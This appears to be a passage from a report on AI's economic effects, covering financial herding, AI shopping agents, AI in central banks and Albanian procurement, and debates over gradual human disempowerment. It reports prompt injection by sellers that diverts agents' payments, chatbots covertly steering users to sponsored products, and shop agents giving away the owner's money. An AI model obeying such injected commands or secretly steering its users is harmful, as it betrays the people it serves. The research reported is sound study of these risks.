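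A year later, the Financial Stability Board (2025) looked more closely at suppliers. Generative AI depends on a few companies for specialised hardware, cloud computing and trained models. The board proposed that authorities track how critical each supplier's service is, how concentrated the market is and how easily a financial firm could replace the supplier. It said the authorities' monitoring was still at an early stage. According to Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025), the board's report listed market correlations among the risks that are particularly hard to monitor, partly because data are limited.

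Herding and reliance on a few suppliers are separate dangers. If one cloud company fails, banks that depend on it may be unable to operate even if their models never make the same mistake. Banks with different suppliers can still all sell on the same day because they follow similar risk rules. Adding suppliers therefore helps protect banks against an outage but does little to prevent that kind of herding.

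According to Kohli, a 2025 Bank of England report also named herding and concentration as threats. Kohli describes work by the economists Danielsson and Uthemann, whose model predicts that AI will make financial crises faster and more severe. They attribute this to common data, the speed of AI, and each trader's stronger incentive to sell when others are selling. That incentive can cause a crash even without errors, because an AI system that expects others to sell may be right to sell first. Better forecasts therefore wouldn't necessarily prevent the crash.

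### Evidence from real markets

Investors following similar rules have disrupted markets before. In October 1987, investors managed $60 billion to $90 billion of shares with formulas that triggered sales as prices fell, and in August 2007 funds with similar holdings sold them together, as Kohli recounts. Ross and colleagues cite the 2010 "flash crash", in which algorithms with similar rules briefly erased nearly $1 trillion of market value. These episodes show that automated selling can trigger more selling, but none involved language models, so they don't show that today's AI makes this more likely.

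Meng and Chen looked for more recent signs in the quarterly holdings that large American investors report to regulators. The average similarity of two investors' portfolios rose from 0.089 in 2013–16 to 0.100 in the following six years, on a scale where 1 means they hold every share in identical proportions. The overlap between their ten largest holdings rose from 38 to 52 percent. Similarity increased further during the market turmoil of 2020.

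AI may have contributed, but the holdings don't show who used it. Meng and Chen inferred its use from other evidence, including how often companies mentioned AI in official filings. The growth of index funds and of a few giant technology companies could also have made portfolios more alike. The researchers tried to rule out such explanations but accept that they couldn't do so completely. Their estimate that AI makes extreme losses 18 to 54 percent larger is even weaker, because it assumes that about 70 percent of institutions use AI, a figure they derived partly from the same rise in similarity. Their minute-by-minute figures for recent crashes come from the model, not market records.

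A better test would need records of what AI agents buy and sell across many firms, which Kohli notes don't yet exist at scale. He proposes that each platform report only the sum of its agents' trades, with a little random noise to protect clients' privacy. In the simulations, a measure combining these totals with share prices and an estimate of how much trades move prices predicted over half of the variation in severe selling. The concentration of model providers, which regulators can find out much more easily, predicted none of the variation.

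## Markets where AI agents buy and sell for people

An AI agent can handle a whole purchase for its user, from finding sellers and comparing their offers to bargaining and paying. If the seller has an agent too, the two can agree on a price without either person reading the conversation. Software can search and haggle much faster than people, so agents should give buyers more choice and increase competition. But experiments since 2025 show many ways an agent can fail to buy what its user wants.

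Suppose the grocer needs a second-hand display fridge. She tells her agent to find one that fits beside the door, as cheaply as possible.

### Stating what the buyer wants

When a shop owner asks an AI agent to buy a fridge, her instruction leaves out most of what she cares about. She would pay more for a fridge that uses less electricity, and she doesn't want a noisy one near the till. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares this problem to writing a contract. She can't rank every possible fridge, just as nobody can write a contract that covers every case, so the agent has to guess what she would want.

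An agent's small errors about what a person wants matter more when a choice has many features. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Liang in which AI "clones" look for matches between people. A clone can search an unlimited number of candidates but represents its person slightly wrongly. When enough traits matter, people in the model do better by meeting just two candidates themselves than by relying on a clone. A fridge has fewer important traits than a business partner, so the grocer should lose less from such errors.

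A grocer buying a fridge through an AI agent could give the agent a longer description, but that may also help sellers. Alavi and Nozari (2026) argue in *When Agents Shop for You* that sellers can infer things about buyers from how buyers describe themselves to their agents. If the grocer explains that her old fridge broke this morning, a seller who learns this has less reason to lower his price.

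### Searching for sellers

Suppose prices for suitable fridges are spread evenly between $800 and $1,200, and she can't tell in advance which sellers are cheap. The lowest of N quotes averages

800 + 400/(N + 1) dollars.

A buyer pays $1,000 on average if she gets one quote, $933 if she takes the lower of two, and $900 if she takes the lowest of three. If each quote costs her $50 of her time, she should stop at two, because a third would save only $33. If each quote costs her agent $1, it should collect 19, and the lowest will average $820. Sellers also have to charge less in the first place when they know that buyers compare 19 quotes, which is the main reason to expect more competition.

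In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), mostly at Microsoft, tested how well agents search. They built a simulated market in which agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses. A customer might want a particular Mexican dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating. When the researchers gave each customer's agent the three best matches, the strongest models came close to the highest total gain possible for customers. Agents that had to search did worse, though the leading companies' models still beat the simple rule of picking the cheapest restaurant that served the right dishes.

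Raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they found.

The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it 60 to 100 percent of the time depending on the model and the market. Even in the least biased case, they chose the first offer 4.5 times as often as the third. These shares don't show how much money customers lost, since the first offer is sometimes the best.

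An agent that always takes the first quote would pay $1,000 for the fridge on average. The grocer would still do slightly better than if she found a fridge herself, which would cost her $933 plus $100 of her time. The greater harm is to competition because, as Bansal and colleagues point out, a seller facing such agents gains more by answering quickly than by cutting his price. Requiring agents to collect several proposals before accepting one would be an obvious remedy to try.

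The order in which products appear on a page seems to affect AI agents less than it affects people, at least for recent models. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five models with data on human shoppers. The agents searched more extensively than people, and a low rank reduced their chance of inspecting a product less than it did for people. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), the fifth hotel on a list was recommended 3.7 percentage points less often than the first on average, but one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, favoured the first hotel by about 26 points. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) also found less position bias in most models than in people.

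An earlier experiment in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found much larger effects. Claude Sonnet 4 became five times as likely to choose a product when the product moved from the bottom right corner of the page to the middle of the top row. Telling agents to ignore position barely reduced the effect. The layout and the models were different, and Wadi and Ma found that some position effects shrink when a model reasons more, so a cheap, fast agent may be easier to influence than a slow one.

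### Comparing offers

Labels and wording can also change what an agent buys. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* randomly attached badges to products. For a product with a 10 percent chance of selection, the platform's "Overall Pick" badge raised that chance to between 20 and 43 percent, depending on the model, while a "Sponsored" tag lowered it to about 8 or 9 percent. In another test, a second AI system rewrote one product's description without inventing features, and the product's market share rose by 3 to 6 percentage points on average. Three quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but one brand of toilet paper gained 15 points.

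Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much such wording is worth to a seller. They showed a model two closely matched products, added one sentence to the description of one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. Six kinds of wording each won at least 95 percent of choices when prices were equal, but the price increases needed to cancel their effects ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 percent. On $100 headphones, a seller could charge between $1.60 and $21.40 more, depending on the wording, and still be chosen half the time.

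An agent isn't necessarily wrong to respond to a claim that 10,000 customers chose a product, because the claim, if true, is some evidence of quality. However, "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" contains the same information as "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", and the choice of wording produced one of the largest premiums. People respond to framing too, so this result doesn't show that agents are worse shoppers than their users.

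Some sellers will try to deceive customers' agents. Bansal and colleagues had businesses advertise fake awards or use prompt injection, which means hiding commands to the customer's agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. With GPT-4o and two smaller models, hidden commands often diverted every payment to the dishonest business.

*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) presents a theory in which an assistant can rank the best product first and still lead a person to a worse one, because the alternative shown beside the best product distorts the comparison. Letting the agent make the choice may avoid this error, since the person never sees the misleading pair. Whether buyers end up better off still depends on how the market adjusts.

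### Steering by the company that runs the agent

The "Sponsored" tag slightly reduced sales when the agent had no reason to favour the advertiser, but the company that runs the agent can give it such a reason.

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested which flights 23 models would recommend. The company's instructions encouraged, but did not require, the models to favour certain airlines that paid commission. The sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as the alternative, yet 18 of the models recommended it more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83 percent of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 percent. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64 percent of users who seemed well off and 49 percent of those who seemed poor.

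These were simulated customers, but real ones are also easy to steer. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 frequent readers choose an e-book to receive, and secretly designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored".

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Ordinary search, sponsored books near the top | 22% |
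| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 27% |
| Chatbot that promoted sponsored books | 61% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 56% |
| Chatbot that promoted them while hiding its intent | 41% |

The small drop with labels could be due to chance. Among people whose chatbot promoted books without labels and had not been told to hide the promotion, only 22 percent reported noticing any bias.

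These readers may not have lost much. They were about as likely as the others to keep their book when offered $1 instead, and most of those who kept it didn't change their minds after learning about the sponsorship. But writers of the other books lost sales, and a traveller who pays twice as much for a similar flight is clearly worse off.

Users may be able to counter sponsored recommendations by asking the agent for a table. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that this short request worked in twelve models. This makes sense because a table puts the prices side by side, but it only helps users who read it before the agent buys.

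### Bargaining

Suppose the agent finds a fridge whose owner would accept as little as $700, and the grocer would pay up to $1,000. Any price in between benefits both, and their combined gain is $300 whatever the price. A better bargaining agent gets its user a larger share of the $300 but doesn't increase the total.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested such a market with real people and their belongings. In December 2025, the company recruited 69 of its employees in San Francisco. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Each had a $100 budget, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what they had bought and sold.

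The agents then traded for a week on Slack, a workplace messaging service. They posted items, made offers and closed deals in ordinary language, without consulting anyone. They listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees later met to exchange the goods. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, the average rating was about 4. Forty-six percent of those asked said they would pay for such a service.

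At the same time, Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market whose deals didn't count. In the real market and one of the others, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants did not know which market was real or how the markets differed.

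| Measure | Difference with Opus instead of Haiku | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | About 2 more | Yes |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 7 points higher | No |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 more | Yes |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 less | Yes |
| Satisfaction with each deal, out of 7 | 0.2 points higher | No |
| Fairness rating, out of 7 | Almost none (4.05 and 4.06) | No |

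In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. The average differences were much smaller, but the median item cost only $12. People in the real market averaged 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases each. At that rate, a weaker agent would cost its user about $14 of the $100 budget, even if it made just as many deals. Anthropic notes that the price estimates may be too high if Opus also found better opportunities.

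Participants with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. After the trading, everyone saw their results from all four markets and ranked them without knowing which models had produced them. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be chance.

This is weaker evidence than the price difference. Even if 70 percent of people really preferred what Opus got them, a test with 28 people would detect that preference only about half the time. Still, people can't easily tell from a single deal what a better agent would have achieved. The owner of the bike would have had no reason to think $38 was a bad price.

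The participants were volunteers from an AI company who traded small items with colleagues, using money from their employer. Anthropic assigned the models at random, so the price advantage is probably real in this market. It could be larger or smaller where strangers bargain over cars or rents.

Hadfield and Koh cite experiments by Zhu and colleagues that found "large disparities" in how well different agents bargain. They also cite Deng and colleagues, who found that language models' bargaining broadly fits economic theory.

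Evidence is mixed on whether the instructions people give their AI agents affect the deals they get. In Project Deal, sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining received about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had set higher asking prices. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining paid no less. Anthropic acknowledges that these results are in some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people's prompting strategies affected their agents' performance.

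If tough instructions do work, everyone has a reason to use them. The grocer might forbid her agent to pay more than $800, hoping to keep $200 of the $300 gain. If the owner forbids his agent to accept less than $900, there is no deal, although both would have been happy with $850. Hadfield and Koh warn that this could become a race to the bottom, because people can set an AI agent's preferences more freely than a human agent's. Project Deal showed no sign of such a race, but its participants were colleagues who wanted to seem nice, so they were unlikely to start one.

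### Committing and paying

Once the agent accepts an offer, an earlier misunderstanding can cost the user money. In Project Deal, one agent judged its user's taste very well but bought him the same snowboard he already owned, because it didn't know he had one. Asking him to confirm the purchase would probably have prevented it, and confirming each purchase is much less tiring than confirming every step.

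Payment systems for agents deal with the narrower problem of showing what a person authorised. Bansal and colleagues describe a protocol that Google developed with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal. It uses digitally signed "mandates" to support payments that agents start. A signature can help show that the grocer authorised her agent to spend up to $1,000, but not that the agent chose the fridge she wanted. Contract law determines whether she must pay for the wrong one.

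### A shop run by AI agents

An agent that runs a shop has to make all these decisions repeatedly, while dealing with customers who may try to exploit it. In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month in 2025. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked Claude into selling tungsten cubes far below cost.

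Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare. Better models probably helped, but so did ordinary business procedures. The agent could now always see what it had paid for an item, and it had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. It still could not pay suppliers itself, so a person checked every purchase.

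Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but refunds tripled, and the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model, so the chief executive shared many of the shopkeeper's weaknesses.

Both agents also agreed to fix a price in advance for a large delivery of onions, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, the shopkeeper offered him a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage.

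Anthropic suspects that many of these mistakes came from training the models to be helpful, which can lead them to please buyers by giving away the owner's money. The customers tried unusually hard to trick the shop, and newer models may be harder to fool. But a shop inside an office faces little competition, so its profits are weak evidence of how an AI-run business would do against ordinary competitors.

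### Effects on the whole market

Researchers have measured how AI agents choose and bargain, but the agents' effect on market prices is still mostly theory. In *Magentic Marketplace*, businesses and customers did not learn from earlier deals, and Project Deal lasted only a week, so neither could show whether sellers eventually cut their prices because agents compare more offers. Sellers' pricing agents might instead keep prices high by responding to one another.

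Prices normally carry information about what people want. If more grocers want quiet fridges, their price rises and manufacturers build more of them. Hadfield and Koh explain that this still works when AI agents do the buying, if there are many buyers and their agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero. If most agents overvalue the same product badge, their mistakes add up, and manufacturers will compete for the badge instead of making quieter fridges.

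Agents' mistakes can also benefit buyers. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Dai and Koh in which agents' distorted choices lower prices enough to leave consumers better off overall. For example, an agent that gives too much weight to price might buy the grocer a noisy fridge, but many such agents would force every seller to charge less.

Cheap search may also overwhelm sellers, a possibility Hadfield and Koh raise as an open question. Suppose a seller needs $10 of his time to write a quote. If a buyer spends $50 to get each quote and collects two, search costs the buyer $100 and the sellers $20, for a total of $120 per sale. If the buyer's agent instead collects 19 quotes at $1 each, the buyer's cost falls to $19, but the sellers' cost rises to $190 and the total to $209. Sellers will try to recover their cost through higher prices. If their agents can also write quotes for $1 each, the total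 falls to $38. The danger is therefore greatest while buyers have agents and sellers still write quotes themselves.

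## Decisions about the national economy and human influence over it

Governments and central banks have given AI much less authority over economic policy than some announcements suggest. Most documented uses are advice, paperwork or experiments. Some researchers still worry that people could lose influence over the whole economy without any government deciding to give up that influence.

### What central banks let AI do

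Central banks use machine learning to estimate growth and inflation before the official figures arrive, and to summarise large amounts of text. These tools help with prediction, but a committee of people still votes on interest rates and has to judge how much unemployment is worth accepting to bring inflation down. The committee keeps formal authority, but the forecast can strongly influence its decision if members have no other picture of the economy to compare it with.

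Aldasoro and Desai (2025) tested whether OpenAI's o3 model could manage a bank's cash in the kind of system that settles large payments between banks immediately. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, published their paper, *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*. A bank can fund its payments by borrowing from the central bank against collateral, which is costly, or by waiting for money from other banks, which causes delays.

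In one scenario, the bank had $10 and two payments of $1 in its queue, and an urgent payment of $10 might arrive in the next period. Making the small payments would leave too little for the urgent one, so the model held them back. In other scenarios, it took account of expected incoming payments and set aside less cash at the start of the day when they were likely. Its answers stayed consistent when the probabilities and amounts changed, but varied slightly between runs as the scenarios became more complicated. An agent also completed a longer questionnaire by itself and referred suspicious cases to a person.

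The test involved no live system or real money. Aldasoro and Desai describe the model's role as the second of five levels of autonomy, where the AI recommends and a human cash manager acts. Banks already use fixed rules for small, non-urgent payments, and the test doesn't show that a language model would do better. Even a fully autonomous version would control only one bank's payments and would not set the central bank's policy.

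The scenarios also involved only one bank's agent at a time. Suppose two banks owe each other $10, and each has an agent that waits for the other's payment before sending its own. Waiting works well when the other bank pays promptly, but here neither payment goes through. Aldasoro and Desai suggest studying such interactions next. The International Monetary Fund also considers using agents to start payments and manage liquidity experimental, according to Payment Expert's *imf argues against ai payments* (2026).

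### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's parliament approved a government that included Diella, a chatbot with a female avatar, as minister of state for artificial intelligence. Diella began as a guide to the state's online services. Prime Minister Edi Rama gave it a role in public procurement, an area where the European Commission regularly reports irregularities. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026) reports that Diella has no ministry, staff or budget of its own, and that the government never named anyone legally responsible for its decisions.

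A year later, Diella had apparently not decided any tenders. The Balkan Investigative Reporting Network found in September 2026 that Diella's role in tenders was still unclear. The head of the procurement agency told the network that the project was "still in development" and that the technical specifications were only just ready. Antena 3's *Albania a creat un „ministru AI” anticorupție*, which summarises a New York Times article, says that Diella did help people apply for public services online, so they no longer had to bribe officials to get documents quickly.

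Rama has presented plans for a new procurement system in which AI would analyse risks, draft documents and help run tenders. The government's account, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, says that work on the system was about to start and that people would still make the decisions. Diella would gather firms' records from more than 40 public registers. It would also oversee officials as they write specifications, calculate the maximum price for each contract and compare bids. The economy minister hopes to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of next year, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. Rama has also announced a second system, Gjoni, and promised that anyone with concerns can check the process manually, according to Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created*.

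These plans could give Diella considerable real authority even if an official signs every contract. Specifications can decide a tender before anyone bids, so a system that helps write them may influence the outcome more than one that scores the bids. For example, if a road contract requires a machine that only one local firm owns, that firm will win however fairly officials compare the offers.

Rama's speech said that procedures without open competition fell from 31 percent of the total in 2012 to 2.4 percent last year. The figures show real progress, but it can't be attributed to Diella because AI did not yet have an established role in tenders. They will be a useful baseline if Diella or Gjoni starts evaluating bids.

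Prosecutors have accused officials at the agency that built and runs Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group. ABC Color reports no sign that anyone misused Diella's own platform. Still, the case shows why replacing officials with software can't remove corruption by itself. The people who choose Diella's data and can change its settings have personal interests, even though Diella told parliament that it had none.

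### Benefits and rule-writing

The best-known failure in automated benefits involved a formula much simpler than AI. From 2015, under the Robodebt scheme, Australia's government looked for overpayments by spreading a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. A woman who earned $26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would seem to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, even while she was unemployed and entitled to support. The government demanded repayment unless she could show that the calculation was wrong. It eventually refunded hundreds of thousands of people.

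The department kept formal authority, but staff no longer checked most cases before sending a demand. A capable AI system would probably have avoided this mistake. But any mistake it did make could also have affected everyone at once, whereas a careless official affects only the cases she handles.

AI could also help write laws. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely on it increasingly for advice on which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law says. Legislators would keep formal authority because they would still vote. But a legislator who asks an AI system to explain a bill that another AI system drafted is in much the same position as the purchasing manager who signs orders she has no time to understand.

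### When people can predict the rule

People and firms change their behaviour when they can predict what a government will do. The economist Robert Lucas pointed out in 1976 that this can make past data a poor guide to the effects of a new policy. An AI system trained on such data can therefore predict those effects poorly, even if its predictions were accurate before the government started using it.

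Suppose a government awards 1,000 contracts a year and criminals have rigged 100 of them. Eighty of the rigged tenders have only one bidder, as do 120 honest ones. An AI system learns this pattern and flags every tender with one bidder. Investigators check the 200 flagged tenders and find that 80 of them, or 40 percent, are rigged.

The criminals soon work out the rule. In 60 of the 80 cases, they arrange for a friendly company to submit a losing bid. The system now flags 140 tenders, of which only 20 are rigged, and it misses 80 rigged tenders instead of 20. The share of contracts with a single bidder has fallen from 20 to 14 percent, so competition appears to have improved in the official statistics. Rama cited this measure for Albania, where 23 percent of contracts had one bidder in 2025, compared with 32 percent in the European Union. A further fall after AI is introduced would be encouraging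 only if the extra bids were genuine.

Retraining the system on recent cases will help until the criminals adapt again. Keeping the rule secret may also help, but it makes it harder for honest firms to plan their bids or challenge a mistake. The government could investigate some tenders at random, as the supermarket chain could with its invoices, or check things that are hard to fake, such as whether the contractor built the road.

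Predictable rules can help as well as harm. If firms expect the central bank to raise interest rates whenever inflation rises, they may increase their prices less. But if banks expect the central bank to lend to them whenever they run short, they may keep too little cash. A central bank therefore has to consider how people will respond to its rule as well as how the rule would have performed in the past. Aldasoro and Desai suggest that AI agents could simulate some of these responses before a policy changes. The simulation would be useful only if the agents behaved like real banks. Researchers could test this by comparing the agents' behavior with what banks did after earlier policy changes.

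### How people steer an economy

Nobody runs a market economy, but people's wishes still influence what it produces. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this influence depends heavily on the economy's need for people. If AI does more of the work and makes more of the decisions, people could lose the influence they have through work, spending, ownership and votes, even while output grows. In their account, firms and governments would hand over control because each handover seemed useful and because rivals were doing the same. This could happen even if AI systems never sought power or disobeyed instructions.

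Work gives people an income and makes employers depend on them. Employees can strike, leave, or refuse to join a company they consider harmful, but these choices put less pressure on a company that can use AI instead. Kulveit and colleagues note that wages have long made up about 60 percent of income in the American economy, and expect this labour share to fall towards zero if AI replaces most human work.

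The labour share has been falling for decades. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that it fell from 67.8 to 58.4 percent between 1987 and 2019. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) uses a different series and finds a decline of about 19 percent from a peak in 1960. It attributes the fall to globalisation and earlier automation, and later to the growth of a few very successful firms. Much of the decline happened before generative AI existed, so a further fall wouldn't by itself prove that AI was the cause.

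Firms learn what to produce from what people buy. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American output, and people earn most of that money by working. An imaginary economy shows how people could become richer and lose influence at the same time. In this economy, 100 people have a total income of $10 million a year. Everyone earns $60,000 in wages, and the other $4 million goes to the ten people who own all the capital. The 90 people without capital receive 54 percent of all income.

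AI then raises total income tenfold, to $100 million, but the labour share falls from 60 to 10 percent. Everyone now earns $100,000 in wages. The 90 people without capital are two thirds better off, but their share of total income has fallen to 9 percent, so firms have much less reason to make what those people want. Kulveit and colleagues call this sort of change relative disempowerment.

It could become absolute if people compete with AI companies for scarce resources such as land and energy. If the price of land rose tenfold along with total income, a wage of $100,000 would buy only a sixth as much land as $60,000 did before. People might then be unable to afford a house with a garden, even if computing and entertainment were almost free.

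**Ownership** gives shareholders the right to a firm's profits and a say in who runs it. As AI makes more of a firm's decisions, shareholders could receive larger dividends but understand less about what the firm does. They would keep formal authority, but their real authority would depend on whether they could judge the AI's decisions and afford to reverse them.

Voting is the most visible way for citizens to influence a government, but governments also depend on them for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence has encouraged governments to educate people and give them political rights. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, whereas an automated force might not refuse.

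Some writers compare a government that lives on taxes from AI with a rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil and so depends less on its people. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison but wrongly claims that most people in states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both governments use oil money to provide extensive public services, so the Gulf states better illustrate how people can live in comfort with little say over policy. Norway also grew rich from oil but has stayed democratic. It was a democracy before it found the oil, which suggests that institutions can survive the change if they are strong enough beforehand.

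Attempts to restore one form of human influence over the economy can make people rely more on another. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* proposes taxing AI before governments lose their reason to serve citizens. The revenue could replace lost wages, but people would then depend on the government for their income while the government depended on AI companies for its revenue. Kulveit and colleagues recognise this problem in their own proposal to tax and redistribute AI's profits. The tax could still be better than leaving people with no income, especially if the law made it hard for a future government to withdraw the payments.

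### Would owners and voters keep control?

The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that people were ever in control of the economy. In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), he expects AI to be fairly decentralised, with many human owners and plenty of checks and balances. He sees no reason to think that AI systems would unite against people, since American and Chinese systems are unlikely to cooperate much.

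The writer Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that the argument doesn't need AI systems to cooperate with each other. An owner who wants to earn more will let her AI act freely if constant supervision makes it slower than a rival's. As others do the same, owners will gradually lose control of what they legally own. This is the same competitive pressure that firms face, extended to everyone. The lending example showed that it depends on how much speed is worth and who pays for mistakes, so it probably won't be equally strong across the economy.

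Cowen's point about ownership is harder to dismiss than his point about collusion, which Mowshowitz rightly says misses the argument. Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, develops the ownership point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes. He argues that if AI replaces workers but can't own anything, all the income that used to go to wages will go to the human owners of capital. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition among cheap copies could push those wages very low, and governments could tax what was left. In the imaginary economy, people still receive all the income after AI arrives, but the ten owners' share rises from 46 to 91 percent, so most people lose influence to those owners rather than to AI.

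Davidson therefore thinks power is much more likely to become extremely concentrated among a few people than to be lost by everyone. He guesses that, if developers make AI reliably follow human intentions, universal disempowerment is about ten times less likely. The heads of leading governments and AI companies would have strong reasons to keep their power and truthful AI advisers to warn them. They would also need to coordinate with only a few others, but their keeping power would not protect the other 90 people in the example.

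David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, offers a historical answer in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings also kept their titles while losing nearly all their power. Ownership at the start of a rapid change doesn't guarantee influence at the end, but the comparison with AI has limits. English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, and the aristocrats were overtaken by other people rather than by AI. Aristocrats also had no AI advisers that could move their money into new industries such as cotton mills.

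Property rights also depend on governments. A worker who loses her savings can usually earn more, but someone who lives entirely on dividends has no other income if the government seizes her shares. Davidson's argument about ownership therefore relies on people keeping their influence over government.

Some lawyers would let AI systems run companies. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes AI-run corporations with human owners, and responds to the objection that they would speed up human disempowerment. It argues that the gains from automation will go somewhere in any case, and that human owners would have no reason to let an AI spend a company's assets on goals they didn't share. This is a good reason to require human owners, though they can stop such spending only if they notice it.

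### Would AI represent people's wishes better?

People can lose the habit of making decisions without losing influence. Davidson argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded or incompetent, and that an AI that reliably served their interests could make better decisions for them. Refusing to hand control to such an AI might be a serious mistake. Kulveit and colleagues also see some promise in AI delegates that would represent ordinary people and keep up with faster institutions.

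Suppose a town must decide whether to spend $5 million on a bus network or a new road. At present, 40 people come to a meeting and the loudest usually get their way. An AI system could instead interview all 20,000 residents, explain the costs and find that most prefer the buses. More people would influence the decision, although fewer would debate it. However, the result would also depend on who wrote the questions. If the road builder supplied the system, the interviews could change people's preferences while seeming to record them.

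The disagreement is partly about whose interests the AI serves. An agent that represents a resident may strengthen her influence, while one that reliably serves a ministry may weaken it, and aligning that agent better with the ministry's goals wouldn't solve the problem. Davidson accepts that truthful assistants may not be enough if people don't choose them. He describes a world where companies profit from flattering AI and customers come to prefer systems that play down the loss of control. He found this version of the argument more convincing than he had expected, though he still considers other dangers more likely.

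Davidson also thinks gradual problems are easier to correct because people can watch them develop and use better AI to respond. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the people who notice the problem will already have lost the influence they need to fix it. Both could be right at different stages. A government can reverse its first automated benefits system fairly easily, but doing so after ten years without experienced staff would be much harder.

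### Does past automation offer reassurance?

Earlier machines did not take control of the economy away from people. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people and organisations to remain mostly in control with AI too. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier inventions took over particular tasks. A calculator did the arithmetic, but a person still had to know what to calculate. AI may do both, leaving people without a better job to move into.

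For a time, even a large fall in the labour share could be good for workers. *Resolving the automation paradox* shows that, in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labour share that produces the highest wages depends only on the amount of capital per worker. A standard textbook formula illustrates the point. If s is the labour share and k is capital per worker, the wage is

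s × k^(1 − s).

When k is 10, reducing the labour share from 60 to 43 percent raises the wage by 6 percent, because each worker produces much more. Reducing the share to 30 percent returns the wage to its original level, and any further fall makes workers poorer. *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that more automation would currently raise average wages but also increase inequality.

Rising wages over the next few years would therefore be good news, but they wouldn't show which side is right. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar path, in which wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete. The two sides disagree about whether there will always be enough work that people do better than AI.

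### How to tell whether influence is shrinking

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking several measures, including AI's share of output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much AI spends without supervision. For finance, a useful starting point is a 2024 survey of British financial firms by their regulators, reported in Sisodia's *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026). It found that 55 percent of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 percent were fully autonomous. Repeating the survey would show whether firms were delegating more, although it counts uses, and a single use could involve ten decisions or ten million.

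| Measure | A starting point | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share of income | 58.4% in the US in 2019 | It was falling before generative AI, and wages can rise as it falls |
| Consumer spending as a share of output | About 70% in the US | A few rich people could do most of the spending |
| AI uses that are fully autonomous | 2% in British finance in 2024 | It counts uses, not the number or value of decisions |
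| Spending by AI without approval of each purchase | Not in national accounts | The owner may have set strict and sensible limits |
| Complexity of new laws | No agreed measure | AI could also help people understand the law |

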